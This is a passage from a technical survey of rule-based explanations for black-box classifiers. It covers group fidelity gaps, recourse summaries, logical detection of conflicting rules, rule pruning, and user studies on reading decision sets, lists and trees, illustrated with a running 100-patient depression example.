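| Group | Patients | Labeled depressed by the black box | Labeled depressed by set C | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
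| All patients | 100 | 44 | 40 | 86% |
| Aged under 50 | 50 | 14 | 15 | 90% |
| Aged 50 or over | 50 | 30 | 25 | 82% |
| Aged 50 or over, neither smoke nor exercise | 10 | 6 | 0 | 40% |

For the ten patients in the last row, the explanation is wrong more often than right. No rule covers them, so they get the default label. (With ten patients, 40% is a rough figure, since one more match would make it 50%.)

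*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines two summary measures. The maximum fidelity gap from average is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity of the worst-explained group. The mean fidelity gap is the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups. For the two age groups, the first is 4 percentage points and the second is 8. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses the same two measures.

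Balagopalan and colleagues also prove a result that bears directly on comparisons between groups. Let *r* be the average of the explanation's label minus the black box's label within a group, counting "depressed" as 1 and "healthy" as 0. Then, for two groups,

difference between the groups in the explanation − difference in the black box = *r*₁ − *r*₂.

The black box labels 60% of older patients and 28% of younger ones depressed, a difference of 32 points. Set C labels 50% and 30%, a difference of 20. The gap shrinks by 12 points because set C gives too few "depressed" labels to older patients (*r*₁ = −10 points) and slightly too many to younger ones (*r*₂ = +2 points). A doctor who relied on set C would underestimate how much age matters.

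Higher fidelity doesn't necessarily fix this. Adding a rule that labels the ten patients in the last row depressed raises fidelity to 88% overall and 86% for older patients. But the explanation now labels 70% of older patients depressed, so it overstates the difference between the groups as 40 points. How often each label occurs in each group is worth reporting alongside fidelity.

These gaps occur with real data too. Balagopalan and colleagues explained neural networks and logistic regressions on four datasets, using two kinds of global surrogate: small decision trees and generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. Fidelity for the worst-explained group was between 0 and 13.5 points below average, with the largest gap among law students split into five racial groups. The worst-explained group was not always a minority, so checking only the smallest groups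 isn't enough. Trees that used fewer features could have larger gaps, so shortening an explanation may make it less faithful for some groups. Giving every group the same number of training cases didn't reliably help, and in one test on intensive-care records it made the gap substantially larger. None of the surrogates was a decision set, but nothing in the MUSE objective prevents the same problem in decision sets. Its measure of disagreement counts every case equally, so the search can lower fidelity for a small group to raise it for a large one.

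### Rules about what would change the label

*Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduced AReS, which uses the two-level format to summarize recourse, meaning the changes that would turn an unfavorable label into a favorable one. The outer conditions define groups, and the user restricts those conditions by naming features, as in MUSE. Each inner rule pairs a current state with a changed one.

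Take smokers who don't exercise. Below age 50, the black box labels 12 of 15 depressed, but only one of the ten smokers who do exercise. The recourse rule for this group could read "if exercises = no, then exercises = yes". From 50 on, exercise alone is not enough, because eight of the ten older smokers who exercise also get the label. They would have to stop smoking as well, which puts them in a group where the black box labels one of 15 depressed. (These changes affect the label and need not make anyone less depressed.)

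Unlike MUSE, AReS lets experts influence feature costs. Experts say which of two features is harder to change, since people find this easier than giving numbers. AReS then estimates the costs from their answers, on the assumption that an expert will call feature *i* harder to change than feature *j* with probability e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ), where βᵢ and βⱼ are the costs of the two features. Rawal and Lakkaraju simulated the answers in their experiments.

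Following the AReS rules produced the desired label for 40% to 100% of affected people, depending on the dataset and the black box. The 40% result was for a random forest on credit data, where methods that find a change for each individual did worse. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that errors in the summary can hide bias, especially against groups with little data, and recommend printing each rule's accuracy next to it.

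Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, found AReS much too slow and often ineffective. On a neural network trained on home-equity loan data, AReS ran for 9,999 seconds and found changes that worked for 5.4% of people. Their method reached 93% in under five seconds. It gives everyone in a group the same direction of change but lets the size vary from person to person. AReS prescribes one fixed change per rule, which is either too small for some people or needlessly large for others.

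Two details make the comparison less unfavorable to AReS. Ley and colleagues wrote a faster version that reached 52% in 109 seconds, so part of the failure lies in the implementation. They also used the methods to explain the whole population at once, although AReS is meant for explaining groups and they note that specifying groups makes the problem much simpler. A later benchmark, *CEL* (2026), still reports only moderate success rates for AReS. GLOBE-CE's explanations can be harder to read, however. According to *GLANCE* (2024), turning its directions into concrete actions can produce nearly as many small actions as there are people.

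The results of the user studies differ more sharply. In Rawal and Lakkaraju's study of 21 people, the black box required one racial group to change twice as many features as the others. Of the participants who saw AReS explanations, 90% noticed a bias, compared with 20% of those who saw averaged individual recourses. Ley and colleagues' study had 16 usable participants. None of the eight who used AReS correctly described the bias in either of two models. Of the other eight, who used GLOBE-CE, seven correctly described the bias in the first model and four in the second.

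The kind of bias probably explains much of this. In the AReS study, the bias was visible in the rules. In Ley and colleagues' first model, the rules looked harsher on women, but most rejected women needed only an easy change, whereas most rejected men needed a harder one. Readers could see this only if they knew how many people each rule applied to. The same is true of ordinary decision sets, where two groups can have identical rules but very different shares of people under each, so a customized explanation should print the number of cases beside each rule.

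### Groups the user did not think of

*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, 2020) presents MAME, a method that doesn't require users to name features. MAME starts with a separate linear explanation for each case and penalizes differences between them. As the penalty grows, the explanations merge, forming a tree with single cases at the bottom and one global explanation at the top. The user picks a level of the tree, which determines the number of groups.

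In MAME's explanations of failure records from 2,500 oil wells, an expert looked at a level with four groups and noticed that two of them contained the same type of pump from different manufacturers, though MAME had not been set up to look for this. Users can also specify which cases should have similar explanations. When the researchers added the expert's knowledge of four manufacturer groups, MAME's four clusters matched those groups.

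MAME's drawback is that its groups are clusters of cases with no condition attached. A new case gets the explanation of the nearest training case, so a reader has no rule for telling which group a patient belongs to. A user could use MAME to find features to name in MUSE.

### Constraints, rankings and edits

*ReasonX* offers much finer control over the question. The user writes linear constraints, such as "age ≥ 20" or a minimum loan amount, and the tool returns the rules consistent with them. A constraint that leaves some features open describes a whole group, so someone could ask directly about patients under 30. The user can also add or retract constraints and restrict the answer to selected features.

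The answer still depends on the decision tree that stands in for the black box. If the tree splits age only at 50, a question about patients under 30 gets the same rules as one about patients under 50. But all the answers come from one tree, so they can't contradict each other. MUSE runs a new search for each choice of features, so two of its explanations may label the same patient differently. ReasonX also runs each revised query without reusing earlier results.

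Preferences about the rules themselves are harder to write down. In *PREF-XAI*, Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026) ask the user to rank a few rules that explain a single prediction. Their method infers how much the user cares about each feature and about a rule's length, support and strength of evidence, then uses these preferences to rank all the applicable rules. In one example, 16 rules applied to a tumor that a neural network had labeled benign. A simulated user ranked ten of them, and the method correctly identified the user's top five, including two the user had not ranked.

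The method did so even though it estimated the user's reasons wrongly, giving no weight to rule length when the simulated user cared most about short rules. Ranking ten of 16 rules takes most of the effort of reading all 16, so the benefit should be larger when hundreds of rules apply. As with MUSE, the evidence comes from simulated users. Their preferences had exactly the mathematical form that the method assumes, and real users' preferences may not.

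Other recent tools let people change the rules directly. *Divisi* (2025) searches a dataset for notable subgroups. Users can click a feature in a rule to switch it on or off, or pick other values from a menu, and immediately see how the group's metrics change. If fidelity were one of the metrics, they could also use the interface to look for badly explained groups. *Editable XAI* (2026) lets both the user and the AI system edit the explanation. But if the black box itself doesn't change, an edited rule is a guess about its behavior until someone recomputes the fidelity.

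## Finding and removing conflicts and gaps between rules

Whether an algorithm or a user wrote a decision set, some cases may satisfy two rules with different labels, and others may satisfy no rule. The rules alone don't determine a label for these cases. In the IDS experiments, 14% to 22% of cases needed the default label or the tie-breaker.

### Harmless and conflicting overlap

In set B, the two rules about smokers give the same label to the 15 patients they both cover, so a reader who notices only one of them still gets the right label. The exercise rule and the older-smoker rule give conflicting labels to the ten older smokers who exercise. Siala and colleagues call the first kind of overlap positive and the second negative.

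Only the second kind makes the label depend on the tie-breaker. For these ten patients, MUSE's tie-breaker selects the older-smoker rule. The F1 score, which Lakkaraju and colleagues used for IDS, selects the exercise rule instead (0.75 against 0.67) because that rule covers a larger share of its class. The same three rules label the ten patients depressed under one procedure and healthy under the other, and fidelity is 86% or 80% depending on the procedure.

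Counting conflicts in the data can also miss some. Suppose the data had contained no older smokers who exercise. The overlap metrics of IDS and MUSE would show no conflict in set B, but the next patient could still be an older smoker who exercises. MUSE's tie-breaker would choose "depressed" for that patient because the older-smoker rule would be right for 15 of 15 patients and the exercise rule for 38 of 40, even though none of those 55 patients would be an older smoker who exercises.

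### Checking the rules by logic

Siala and colleagues avoid this problem by checking the conditions themselves. Two rules overlap if some possible case satisfies both, which is true exactly when the formula

*B* ∧ *Lᵢ* ∧ *Lⱼ*

can be satisfied. *Lᵢ* and *Lⱼ* are the conditions of the two rules, and *B* is background knowledge, meaning facts that hold for every possible case. A SAT solver settles the question. This is a program that either finds true/false values that satisfy a logical formula or proves that there are none.

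The formula for the exercise rule and the older-smoker rule requires a patient who exercises, smokes and is 50 or over. These conditions are consistent, so the two rules conflict even if no patient in the data meets them. The formula for the exercise rule and the inactive-smoker rule requires a patient who both exercises and does not exercise, so these rules can never overlap.

Background knowledge matters when predicates are related. In an example from Siala and colleagues, one rule requires a weight above 90 and another a weight below 85. A solver that treats each predicate as a separate true/false variable cannot detect the contradiction without a constraint stating that any weight above 90 is also at least 85.

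In the experiments, a program generated this kind of background knowledge from the values in the rules. The background knowledge did not include other facts, such as which illnesses occur only in children, so some of the conflicts found may involve impossible cases. Since counting conflicts in the data understates them and the logical check can overstate them, it makes sense to have the solver list the possible conflicts and then ask someone who knows the subject which ones could really occur.

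One more call to the solver finds gaps. The default label can apply only if

*B* ∧ ¬*L₁* ∧ … ∧ ¬*Lᵣ*

can be satisfied, where *r* is the number of rules. For set B, the solver would return a non-smoker who does not exercise. A fourth rule that labels all non-smokers healthy would make the formula unsatisfiable. It would close the gap without changing any label.

When two rules conflict, the user can invent a patient to whom both apply and check which rule agrees with the black box's prediction. This check isn't possible for rules learned from true labels, because nobody knows an invented patient's true diagnosis. The user has to fill in the features that the rules don't mention, though, and unrealistic values could give a misleading answer.

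### When a single rule is a sufficient reason

A sufficient reason for a label is a set of feature values that guarantees the label whatever the other features are. Siala and colleagues prove that if a rule applies to a case and cannot overlap any rule with a different label, the rule's conditions are a sufficient reason for the label the decision set gives that case.

In set B, smoking without exercising guarantees the label "depressed", because the only rule that overlaps the inactive-smoker rule assigns the same label. Exercising alone does not guarantee "healthy". For a 30-year-old smoker who exercises, the sufficient reason is "exercises and is under 50", but the exercise rule has no age condition.

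A sufficient reason can still contain unnecessary predicates. One of the six non-overlapping rules from the first section labels patients depressed if they smoke, exercise and are 50 or over. The exercise predicate is redundant because another rule already gives the same label to older smokers who don't exercise. Siala and colleagues call this global redundancy. A predicate is locally redundant if it follows from the rest of its own rule. For example, if only adults can have a salary, "age > 10" is redundant in a rule that already requires one. The solver can detect both kinds.

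Four of the six rules each contain one globally redundant predicate. Removing these reduces the total number of predicates from 16 to 12 and leaves every label unchanged. The result is the smallest exact set from the section on searching, in which each rule has two predicates and overlapping rules always agree. Allowing this harmless overlap makes the rules shorter, but MUSE's objective penalizes it as heavily as conflict.

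Siala and colleagues also prove that if a decision set has no conflicting overlap and no redundant predicates, the conditions of a rule that applies are a minimal sufficient reason, from which nothing can be dropped. This is true of the 12-predicate set, but the proof overlooks the default label. Consider these four rules, with "healthy" as the default:

- If smokes = yes and exercises = no, then depressed.
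- If smokes = yes and age ≥ 50, then depressed.
- If exercises = yes and smokes = no, then healthy.
- If exercises = yes and age < 50, then healthy.

There are no conflicts, and no predicate is redundant under their definition, which considers only what the rules cover. The third rule still doesn't give a minimal reason. Non-smokers who don't exercise also get "healthy" by default, so not smoking is enough by itself. The result that such rules give minimal reasons holds when the default can never apply, which the solver can confirm.

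Both results apply to the rule set, not the black box. In the 12-predicate set, being 50 or over and not exercising is a minimal sufficient reason for "depressed", but the black box gives a different label to four of the 25 patients who fit that description.

### How common conflicts are

Siala and colleagues tested 127 decision sets from Orange and found that about 50% of differently labeled pairs of rules conflicted. For Boomer, the rate was 99% in tests of 180 decision sets. Boomer's conflicts are intentional, because it uses boosting, which adds up the contributions of many overlapping rules to get an accurate prediction, and its rules were not meant to be read one at a time.

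The Orange figure is more worrying, because readers might well take those rules at face value. It arises because Orange's decision sets had 175 rules on average, with at most about three predicates each, and two short rules about different features can nearly always apply to the same case. The figure counts pairs of rules, so it doesn't show how many actual cases fall under conflicting rules.

Both tools learn from true labels. The same researchers also tested Anchors, in which each rule, or anchor, explains one prediction of a black box. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) required each anchor to match the black box's label on at least 95% of similar cases. They considered conflicts between anchors possible but unlikely, partly because each anchor is so precise and partly because their procedure for picking a few anchors to show favors low overlap. If a conflict did occur, they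 would alert the user and perhaps raise the threshold.

Siala and colleagues repeated the original setup with three datasets and four kinds of model, and found conflicting anchors in all 12 combinations. Depending on the combination, 0.25% to 9.38% of the pairs of anchors with different labels conflicted (54 to 3,212 pairs). They compared all the anchors generated for the validation data, so the experiment doesn't test whether the picking procedure would have removed the conflicts.

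High precision limits how many cases a conflict between anchors can affect. Suppose two anchors with different labels each cover 1,000 cases and are correct on 95% of them. At least one anchor is wrong on each case they share, and together they make only 100 errors, so they share at most 100 cases. Conflicts between anchors can therefore be common even if each affects few cases. The limit is looser for rules with lower precision.

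### How CFIRE creates conflicts

CFIRE, which the section on weights compared with Anchors, shows how conflicts can arise from the way a method builds its rules. Müller and colleagues designed it to combine many local explanations into a global one. It treats each class separately:

1. Collect the cases to which the black box gives the class label.
2. Run a local explainer, such as LIME, on each case. Keep the features that account for more than 1% of the total importance.
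3. Find sets of features that are important together in at least 1% of these cases. Keep only closed sets, to which no feature can be added without losing some of the cases. This shortens the list without losing information.
4. For each feature set, draw the smallest box around the cases for which those features are important. A box is a range for each feature, so it works as a rule. If it also contains cases from other classes, use a decision tree to divide it into smaller boxes.
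5. Choose boxes until they cover all the cases of the class, as far as possible, each time taking the box that adds the most new ones. This is a standard shortcut for the set cover problem.

Step 4 compares each box with the cases of other classes, but not with the boxes of those classes. Boxes of different classes can therefore overlap where the data contain no cases, and new cases may later fall in the overlap. The method also allows a few cases of other classes inside a box to avoid very complicated trees.

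Müller and colleagues give an example of two rules about blood donors. The first predicts no donation if the amount given so far is between 250 and 4,250. The second predicts a donation if the amount is between 1,250 and 8,500 and the recency of the last donation is between 1 and 4. A donor with an amount of 2,000 and a recency of 3 satisfies both rules, while one with an amount of 5,000 and a recency of 10 satisfies neither. Gaps like this are partly deliberate, since CFIRE never extends a box beyond the observed values. This avoids the unsupported predictions that a rule with no upper limit can make, but it leaves more cases unexplained.

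### Removing conflicts

In *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026) measured how often these conflicts affect actual cases, defining ambiguity as the share of cases that satisfy rules for more than one class. They used CFIRE with three local explainers on 700 neural networks trained for 14 tasks.

Average ambiguity ranged from 2% to 88%, depending on the task and the explainer. On ionosphere, a radar dataset, it was 88% with the explainer KernelSHAP but 15% with Integrated Gradients, and the F1 score was the same. Explanations can also be highly ambiguous when their fidelity is high. On one credit dataset, they had an F1 score of 0.87 against the black box's labels, although 79% of cases satisfied rules for both classes.

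They address this by deleting rules that rarely decide a label. They count how often CFIRE's tie-breaker selects each rule. They first remove the rules it never selects, then those it selects once, and so on, stopping before accuracy on the data used to build the explanation falls by more than a set tolerance. The table shows the average relative changes on test data.

| Local explainer | Size, no tolerance | Ambiguity, no tolerance | Size, 5% tolerance | Ambiguity, 5% tolerance |
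| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP | −16% | −21% | −45% | −47% |
| LIME | −8% | −9% | −37% | −32% |
| Integrated Gradients | −5% | −5% | −31% | −32% |

Test F1 changed by less than 0.1% on average, even with the 5% tolerance, so many of the deleted rules had added length and contradictions but almost no fidelity. Some tasks stayed ambiguous. On the autouniv dataset, for example, 30% to 50% of cases still satisfied rules for several classes after pruning.

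Pruning can't help when both conflicting rules are needed. In set B, every rule determines the label of at least 15 patients. Deleting the inactive-smoker rule, which determines the fewest, would lower fidelity from 86% to 77%, well beyond a 5% tolerance. Rewriting the exercise rule works better, as the table shows.

| Change to set B | Rules | Predicates | Patients covered | Patients in conflict | Fidelity |
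| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 5 | 80 | 10 | 86% |
| Delete the older-smoker rule | 2 | 3 | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Limit the exercise rule to non-smokers | 3 | 6 | 70 | 0 | 86% |
| Replace it with one rule for non-smokers and one for under-50s | 4 | 8 | 80 | 0 | 86% |
| Also add rules for the two remaining pairs of conditions | 6 | 12 | 100 | 0 | 88% |

Narrowing the exercise rule removes the conflict but opens a gap, because no rule now covers younger smokers who exercise, and they get the default label. Closing the gap takes another rule, so a user limited to six predicates has to choose between a conflict and a gap. The gap is usually the lesser problem because the explanation can still give the default label.

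Limiting overlap regardless of labels is less reliable. GraphRules, an algorithm by Antony and colleagues, takes the rule with the highest coverage, discards every rule that overlaps it by more than a set rate, and repeats. With a limit of 50%, it would reduce set B to set A. It would discard the older-smoker rule for sharing 60% of its patients with the inactive-smoker rule, even though both predict the same label. The older-smoker rule's 40% overlap with the exercise rule, which predicts a different label, is within the limit.

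### Allowing overlap only where rules agree

In *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, Yang and van Leeuwen (2024) object to all tie-breaking. If a tie-breaker always prefers one rule to another, the lower-ranked rule determines the label only when the higher-ranked one doesn't apply, as in a decision list, but the rule set doesn't show this order. Their earlier paper, *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification*, gives the example of a rule set that labels a patient as having flu because of a fever. If a higher-ranked rule assigns dysentery to anyone with blood in the stool, a full explanation must add that this patient has no blood in the stool.

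In their method, called TURS, each rule gives a probability for every label. When several rules apply, the predicted probabilities are the proportions of each label among all the cases that satisfy at least one of those rules. With the black box's labels, the exercise rule in set B gives a 20% probability of "depressed" and the older-smoker rule gives 92%. Together they cover 65 patients, 25 of whom the black box labels depressed, so the ten patients who satisfy both rules get a probability of 38%.

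This is a poor estimate, since the black box labels eight of those ten depressed, but it serves a purpose. TURS looks for the rule set that gives the shortest combined description of the rules and the labels, and bad estimates make the labels take longer to describe. Conflicting rules therefore lower a rule set's score during learning. The inactive-smoker and older-smoker rules, which give 90% and 92%, produce a joint estimate of 88% and lose little. (The earlier version let a narrow rule override a broad one that contained it, as an exception. The later version has no such priority.)

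Yang and van Leeuwen tested the method on 31 datasets. On eight of them, the learned rules didn't overlap. On most of the others, overlapping rules gave very similar probabilities, although they disagreed more on three datasets. Replacing the joint estimate with that of a randomly chosen applicable rule changed the AUC by less than 0.01, so it hardly mattered which rule a reader looked at. The choice made a noticeably larger difference for CN2.

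In these experiments, TURS predicted true labels, but a user could also train it on a black box's labels. However, TURS has no equivalent of MUSE's size limits. For a dataset with 12 classes, it learned 156 rules with 687 predicates.

### When a list or a tree is the better choice

Besides having no ties to break, a decision list can be much shorter than a conflict-free decision set. This one matches the black box on 88 of the 100 patients:

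- If smokes = yes and age ≥ 50, then depressed.
- Else if smokes = no and age < 50, then healthy.
- Else if exercises = yes, then healthy.
- Else depressed.

It has five predicates, whereas the conflict-free set with the same fidelity has 12. The third line is the exercise rule from set B, which no longer conflicts with the older-smoker rule because it now comes after that rule. The drawback is that readers can't interpret the third line correctly without the first.

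Finding a short reason for one patient's label can also be difficult with a list, because the reason has to rule out the earlier lines. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) proves that computing minimal sufficient reasons is hard in general for lists, unlike for trees. A SAT solver computed them quickly for the lists tested, but that doesn't help a reader working by hand.

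A decision tree states every condition on each path, but some are often unnecessary. According to *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), the number of unnecessary features on a path can grow without limit as the total number of features grows. Siala and colleagues found globally redundant predicates in 175 of 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and the analysis of 21 trees ran out of time. About a third of the predicates in the affected trees were redundant. The share was about 10% in trees from a tool that searches for optimal trees. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) describes how to compute a shorter reason for each path from the tree alone, so the user can compute the reasons once and print them.

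A short decision list suits readers who check one case at a time, starting from the top rule. A decision tree with shortened reasons is better if each person needs a justification that stands alone. Decision sets are most useful to readers who want to know what leads to a particular label, if a solver has found no conflicts among the rules. If many conflicts remain after pruning and rewriting, as they might for autouniv, a list or tree is safer.

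## Testing whether people understand the rules

The choice between a set, a list and a tree depends on how well people read each one. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this for both IDS and MUSE. They showed people rules, asked questions about them, and recorded how often people answered correctly and how long they took to answer.

### What the questions measure

In the MUSE study, Lakkaraju and colleagues asked participants whether, based on the explanation, they could be absolutely sure that a 65-year-old woman was healthy and, if not, what else must hold for her to get that label.

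An answer is right if it follows from the explanation, even if the black box does something different. Suppose the explanation is set C and the patient is an older non-smoker. The printed rules guarantee "healthy" only if the patient also exercises. But set C's default label is "healthy", so it gives that label to every older non-smoker. The black box labels six of the ten older non-smokers who don't exercise as depressed, and one of the 15 who do, so these features never guarantee "healthy" from the black box.

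Someone who gives the expected answer has read the explanation correctly but may still be wrong about the black box. People could score perfectly on this kind of test even if the explanation had very low fidelity.

### Decision sets against decision lists

For the IDS study, Lakkaraju and colleagues recruited 47 students from a data-mining course at Stanford, all familiar with "and", "or" and if-then-else. Each student saw either a decision set from IDS or a decision list from Bayesian Decision Lists (BDL), both learned from the medical records. This study involved no black box, so students who read the rules correctly understood the classifier itself.

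Each student answered ten true-or-false questions. Each question gave a few facts about an imaginary patient, such as smoking and a respiratory illness, and asked whether those facts were enough to be absolutely sure of a disease. Each student also wrote two short descriptions of the patients who get a particular diagnosis. Two evaluators graded the descriptions, and the analysis included only those on which they agreed.

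| Measure | Decision set | Decision list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptions correct | 81% | 17% |
| Seconds per correct description | 113 | 397 |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |
| True-or-false answers correct | 97% | 82% |
| Seconds per true-or-false answer | 28 | 36 |

Readers of both the decision set and the decision list sometimes described only one of several rules for a disease. Readers of the set also left out predicates. Readers of the list often forgot that a rule applies only when no earlier rule does, or mentioned other diseases, writing, for example, that a patient without lung cancer probably has depression.

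The gaps in accuracy are large compared with the standard errors, which are six percentage points for each description score and one to two points for the true-or-false scores. The times and word counts for descriptions are less reliable. The students wrote 94 descriptions, and the evaluators agreed on 84 of them (89.36%). If half of those 84 came from readers of the list, only about seven of that group's descriptions were correct, and the averages of 397 seconds and 121 words are based on those seven.

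A correct description based on a list also has to be longer. In the IDS paper's example list, depression appears in the second, fourth and sixth rules. A full description of depressed patients has to exclude everyone the rules in between label diabetic and everyone the first rule labels with lung cancer. The extra length is a drawback of using a list to describe a class, but it isn't evidence that readers were confused.

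The grading may also have favored the set. The guidelines required descriptions to respect the "and", "or" and "else" in the rules, but didn't mention ties or the default label. A reader of set B could write that patients who exercise are healthy, which repeats the exercise rule correctly but is wrong about ten of those patients. Nothing in the paper suggests that readers of the set lost marks for ignoring overlapping rules, as readers of the list did for ignoring earlier ones.

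Finally, the two explanations had different content. Different algorithms had learned them, and the set had rules for all six diseases while the list had rules for only four. A cleaner test would present the same classifier in both formats. The five-predicate list and the 12-predicate set from the previous section would work, since they label all 100 patients identically. It should also include the task of finding a single patient's label, which suits lists better.

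### The MUSE studies

The MUSE paper reports three studies, all with explanations of the same neural network for diagnosing depression. In the first, 33 participants each saw an explanation from MUSE, IDS or BDL, chosen at random, and answered five questions. In the second, 11 other people answered the same questions with customized explanations. For example, for a question about a patient who smokes and doesn't exercise, they saw an explanation grouped by smoking and exercise.

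| Explanation | Correct answers | Average seconds per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MUSE, customized | 98.3% | 78 |
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 |
| IDS | 89.2% | 231 |
| BDL | 83.7% | 369 |

If the three groups in the first study were equal in size, each gave 55 answers. The scores then correspond to about 52 correct answers for MUSE, 49 for IDS and 46 for BDL. Customized explanations got about 54, two more than MUSE without customization. No whole number of correct answers out of 55 gives exactly 98.3%, so the graders may have given partial credit. Even the six-answer gap between MUSE and BDL is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

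The differences in time are more impressive, especially the halving from 160 to 78 seconds. But Lakkaraju and colleagues give no standard errors for this study, and in groups of 11, one or two very slow readers can shift the average a lot. They also recruited the customized group separately instead of assigning people to it at random, so its members may have been faster to begin with.

The experimenters also gave the customized group an explanation already matched to each question, which real users wouldn't have. The 78 seconds therefore don't include choosing features or waiting for a new search. The result shows that people find an answer faster when the explanation is organized around the question, but we don't know whether they would organize it that way themselves.

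In the third study, 12 people saw explanations from MUSE and LIME and said which they would rather use to answer questions like these. All 12 chose MUSE. This result adds little, though, because early discussions with a few test subjects had already shown that such questions were almost impossible to answer with LIME, which doesn't specify the cases each of its local models applies to.

Lakkaraju and colleagues first reported the results for the 33 and 11 participants two years earlier, when they introduced BETA, so the MUSE paper doesn't count as a replication.

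### Comparisons by other researchers

The closest thing to an independent check is *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), although its authors, like Lakkaraju and colleagues, were testing their own method. They extracted decision trees from black boxes and tested them on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students had to work out, for instance, what change would alter a prediction or which groups were at high risk. For a model of diabetes risk, the researchers compared their tree with a rule list because the IDS code couldn't handle the data, which had 384 features. Bastani and colleagues concluded that their trees were at least as easy to understand as the alternatives, and describe trees and decision sets as equally interpretable.

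*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) describes a survey sent to 70 undergraduates, who used rule-based models to make predictions. They took less than half as long with the paper's compact rule sets as with models from CBA and RIPPER, which don't favor small models in the same way. This supports keeping explanations small, but the compact rules also allowed several values in one condition, so the survey can't separate the effects of size and notation.

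### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Two sets of controlled experiments changed one property of a decision set at a time. Narayanan and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people online. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 for an extended version.

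Both teams wrote rules by hand about the food preferences or medical treatment of aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. In the 2018 version, participants checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules. In the 2019 version, they also chose a recommendation and decided whether changing one input would make a given recommendation right or wrong.

The experiments varied the number of lines, the number of terms in each line's output, and how often conditions recurred. They also varied the number of new concepts, such as "windy", defined as "coughing or checking the news". Some questions had a separate line defining each new concept, while others spelled out the definition wherever the concept applied. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

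| Change | Recipes, 2018 | Medicine, 2018 | Recipes, 2019 | Medicine, 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more output term per line | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Defining concepts on separate lines | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of conditions | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts slowed readers most, and naming those concepts slowed them further, which surprised both teams. Repeating the conditions for "high-risk patient" in each rule that needs them might therefore work better than shortening the decision set by defining the term once and reusing it.

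Going from two lines to ten added about 8 to 9 seconds in 2019 and 26 to 30 seconds in 2018. In 2019, the number of lines had a statistically significant effect for only one of the two topics (recipes according to the text, though the results table suggests medicine), and repeated conditions had no significant effect.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy in the 2019 study. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so harder rules made people slower rather than less accurate. The type of question mattered more. Questions about a changed input were the hardest, and participants answered them significantly less accurately than questions that asked them to choose a recommendation.

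The IDS and MUSE objectives assume that rule count matters, and the experiments support this, but mainly for reading time. The experiments also tested at most ten lines, while MUSE was allowed 20 rules. The participants analyzed could already read rules fairly well. In 2019, only 367 of the 900 recruits met the criteria for the analysis, and most of the others were excluded because they failed the practice questions.

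Overlap between rules is different from repeated conditions, though Lage and colleagues equate the two when they suggest that researchers should worry less about overlap. The exercise rule and the older-smoker rule conflict without sharing a feature, while the exercise rule and the inactive-smoker rule share a feature but never overlap. The experiments show that repeating a condition is fairly harmless, but they don't test what happens when two rules contradict each other.

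The layout of a rule set can affect how quickly people use it as much as its length does. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) reports that lining up each feature in its own column saved about 20 seconds on one task and 10 on another, with no substantial effect on accuracy. That is at least as much time as Lage and colleagues' participants would have saved by reading two lines instead of ten, and changing the layout does not reduce fidelity.

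### Are shorter rules more convincing?

People can apply a rule correctly without finding it believable. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, call a model comprehensible if people make few mistakes applying it, and plausible if they are likely to accept it. They tested whether short rules are more plausible.

Online workers saw pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered the same or a similar number of cases. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible based on its odor, while the long rule used four conditions, including broad gills and a brown spore print. The workers made 1,002 judgments about 158 pairs.

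| Topic | Pairs | Correlation between length and plausibility | Statistically significant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 0.05 | no |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 0.20 | yes |
| Movie ratings | 32 | −0.01 | no |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | yes |

Workers preferred longer rules on two topics and showed no clear preference on the other two. However, the strongest result comes from only ten pairs of rules, and the researchers chose topics on which workers couldn't reliably judge whether a rule was true.

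One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 85% of participants thought that Linda, a woman with a history of activism, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Extra details can make a description feel more probable by making it more typical. But a longer rule can also be more faithful to the black box. Among the 100 patients, "smokers are depressed" matches the black box on 72% of the patients it covers, while "smokers who don't exercise are depressed" matches it on 90%.

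Experts may also want longer rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which doctors rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that listed the evidence from every attribute. They also cite a study in which 100 students found larger models easier to understand on a familiar topic but harder on an unfamiliar one. A doctor and a data-mining student might therefore rank the same two explanations differently.

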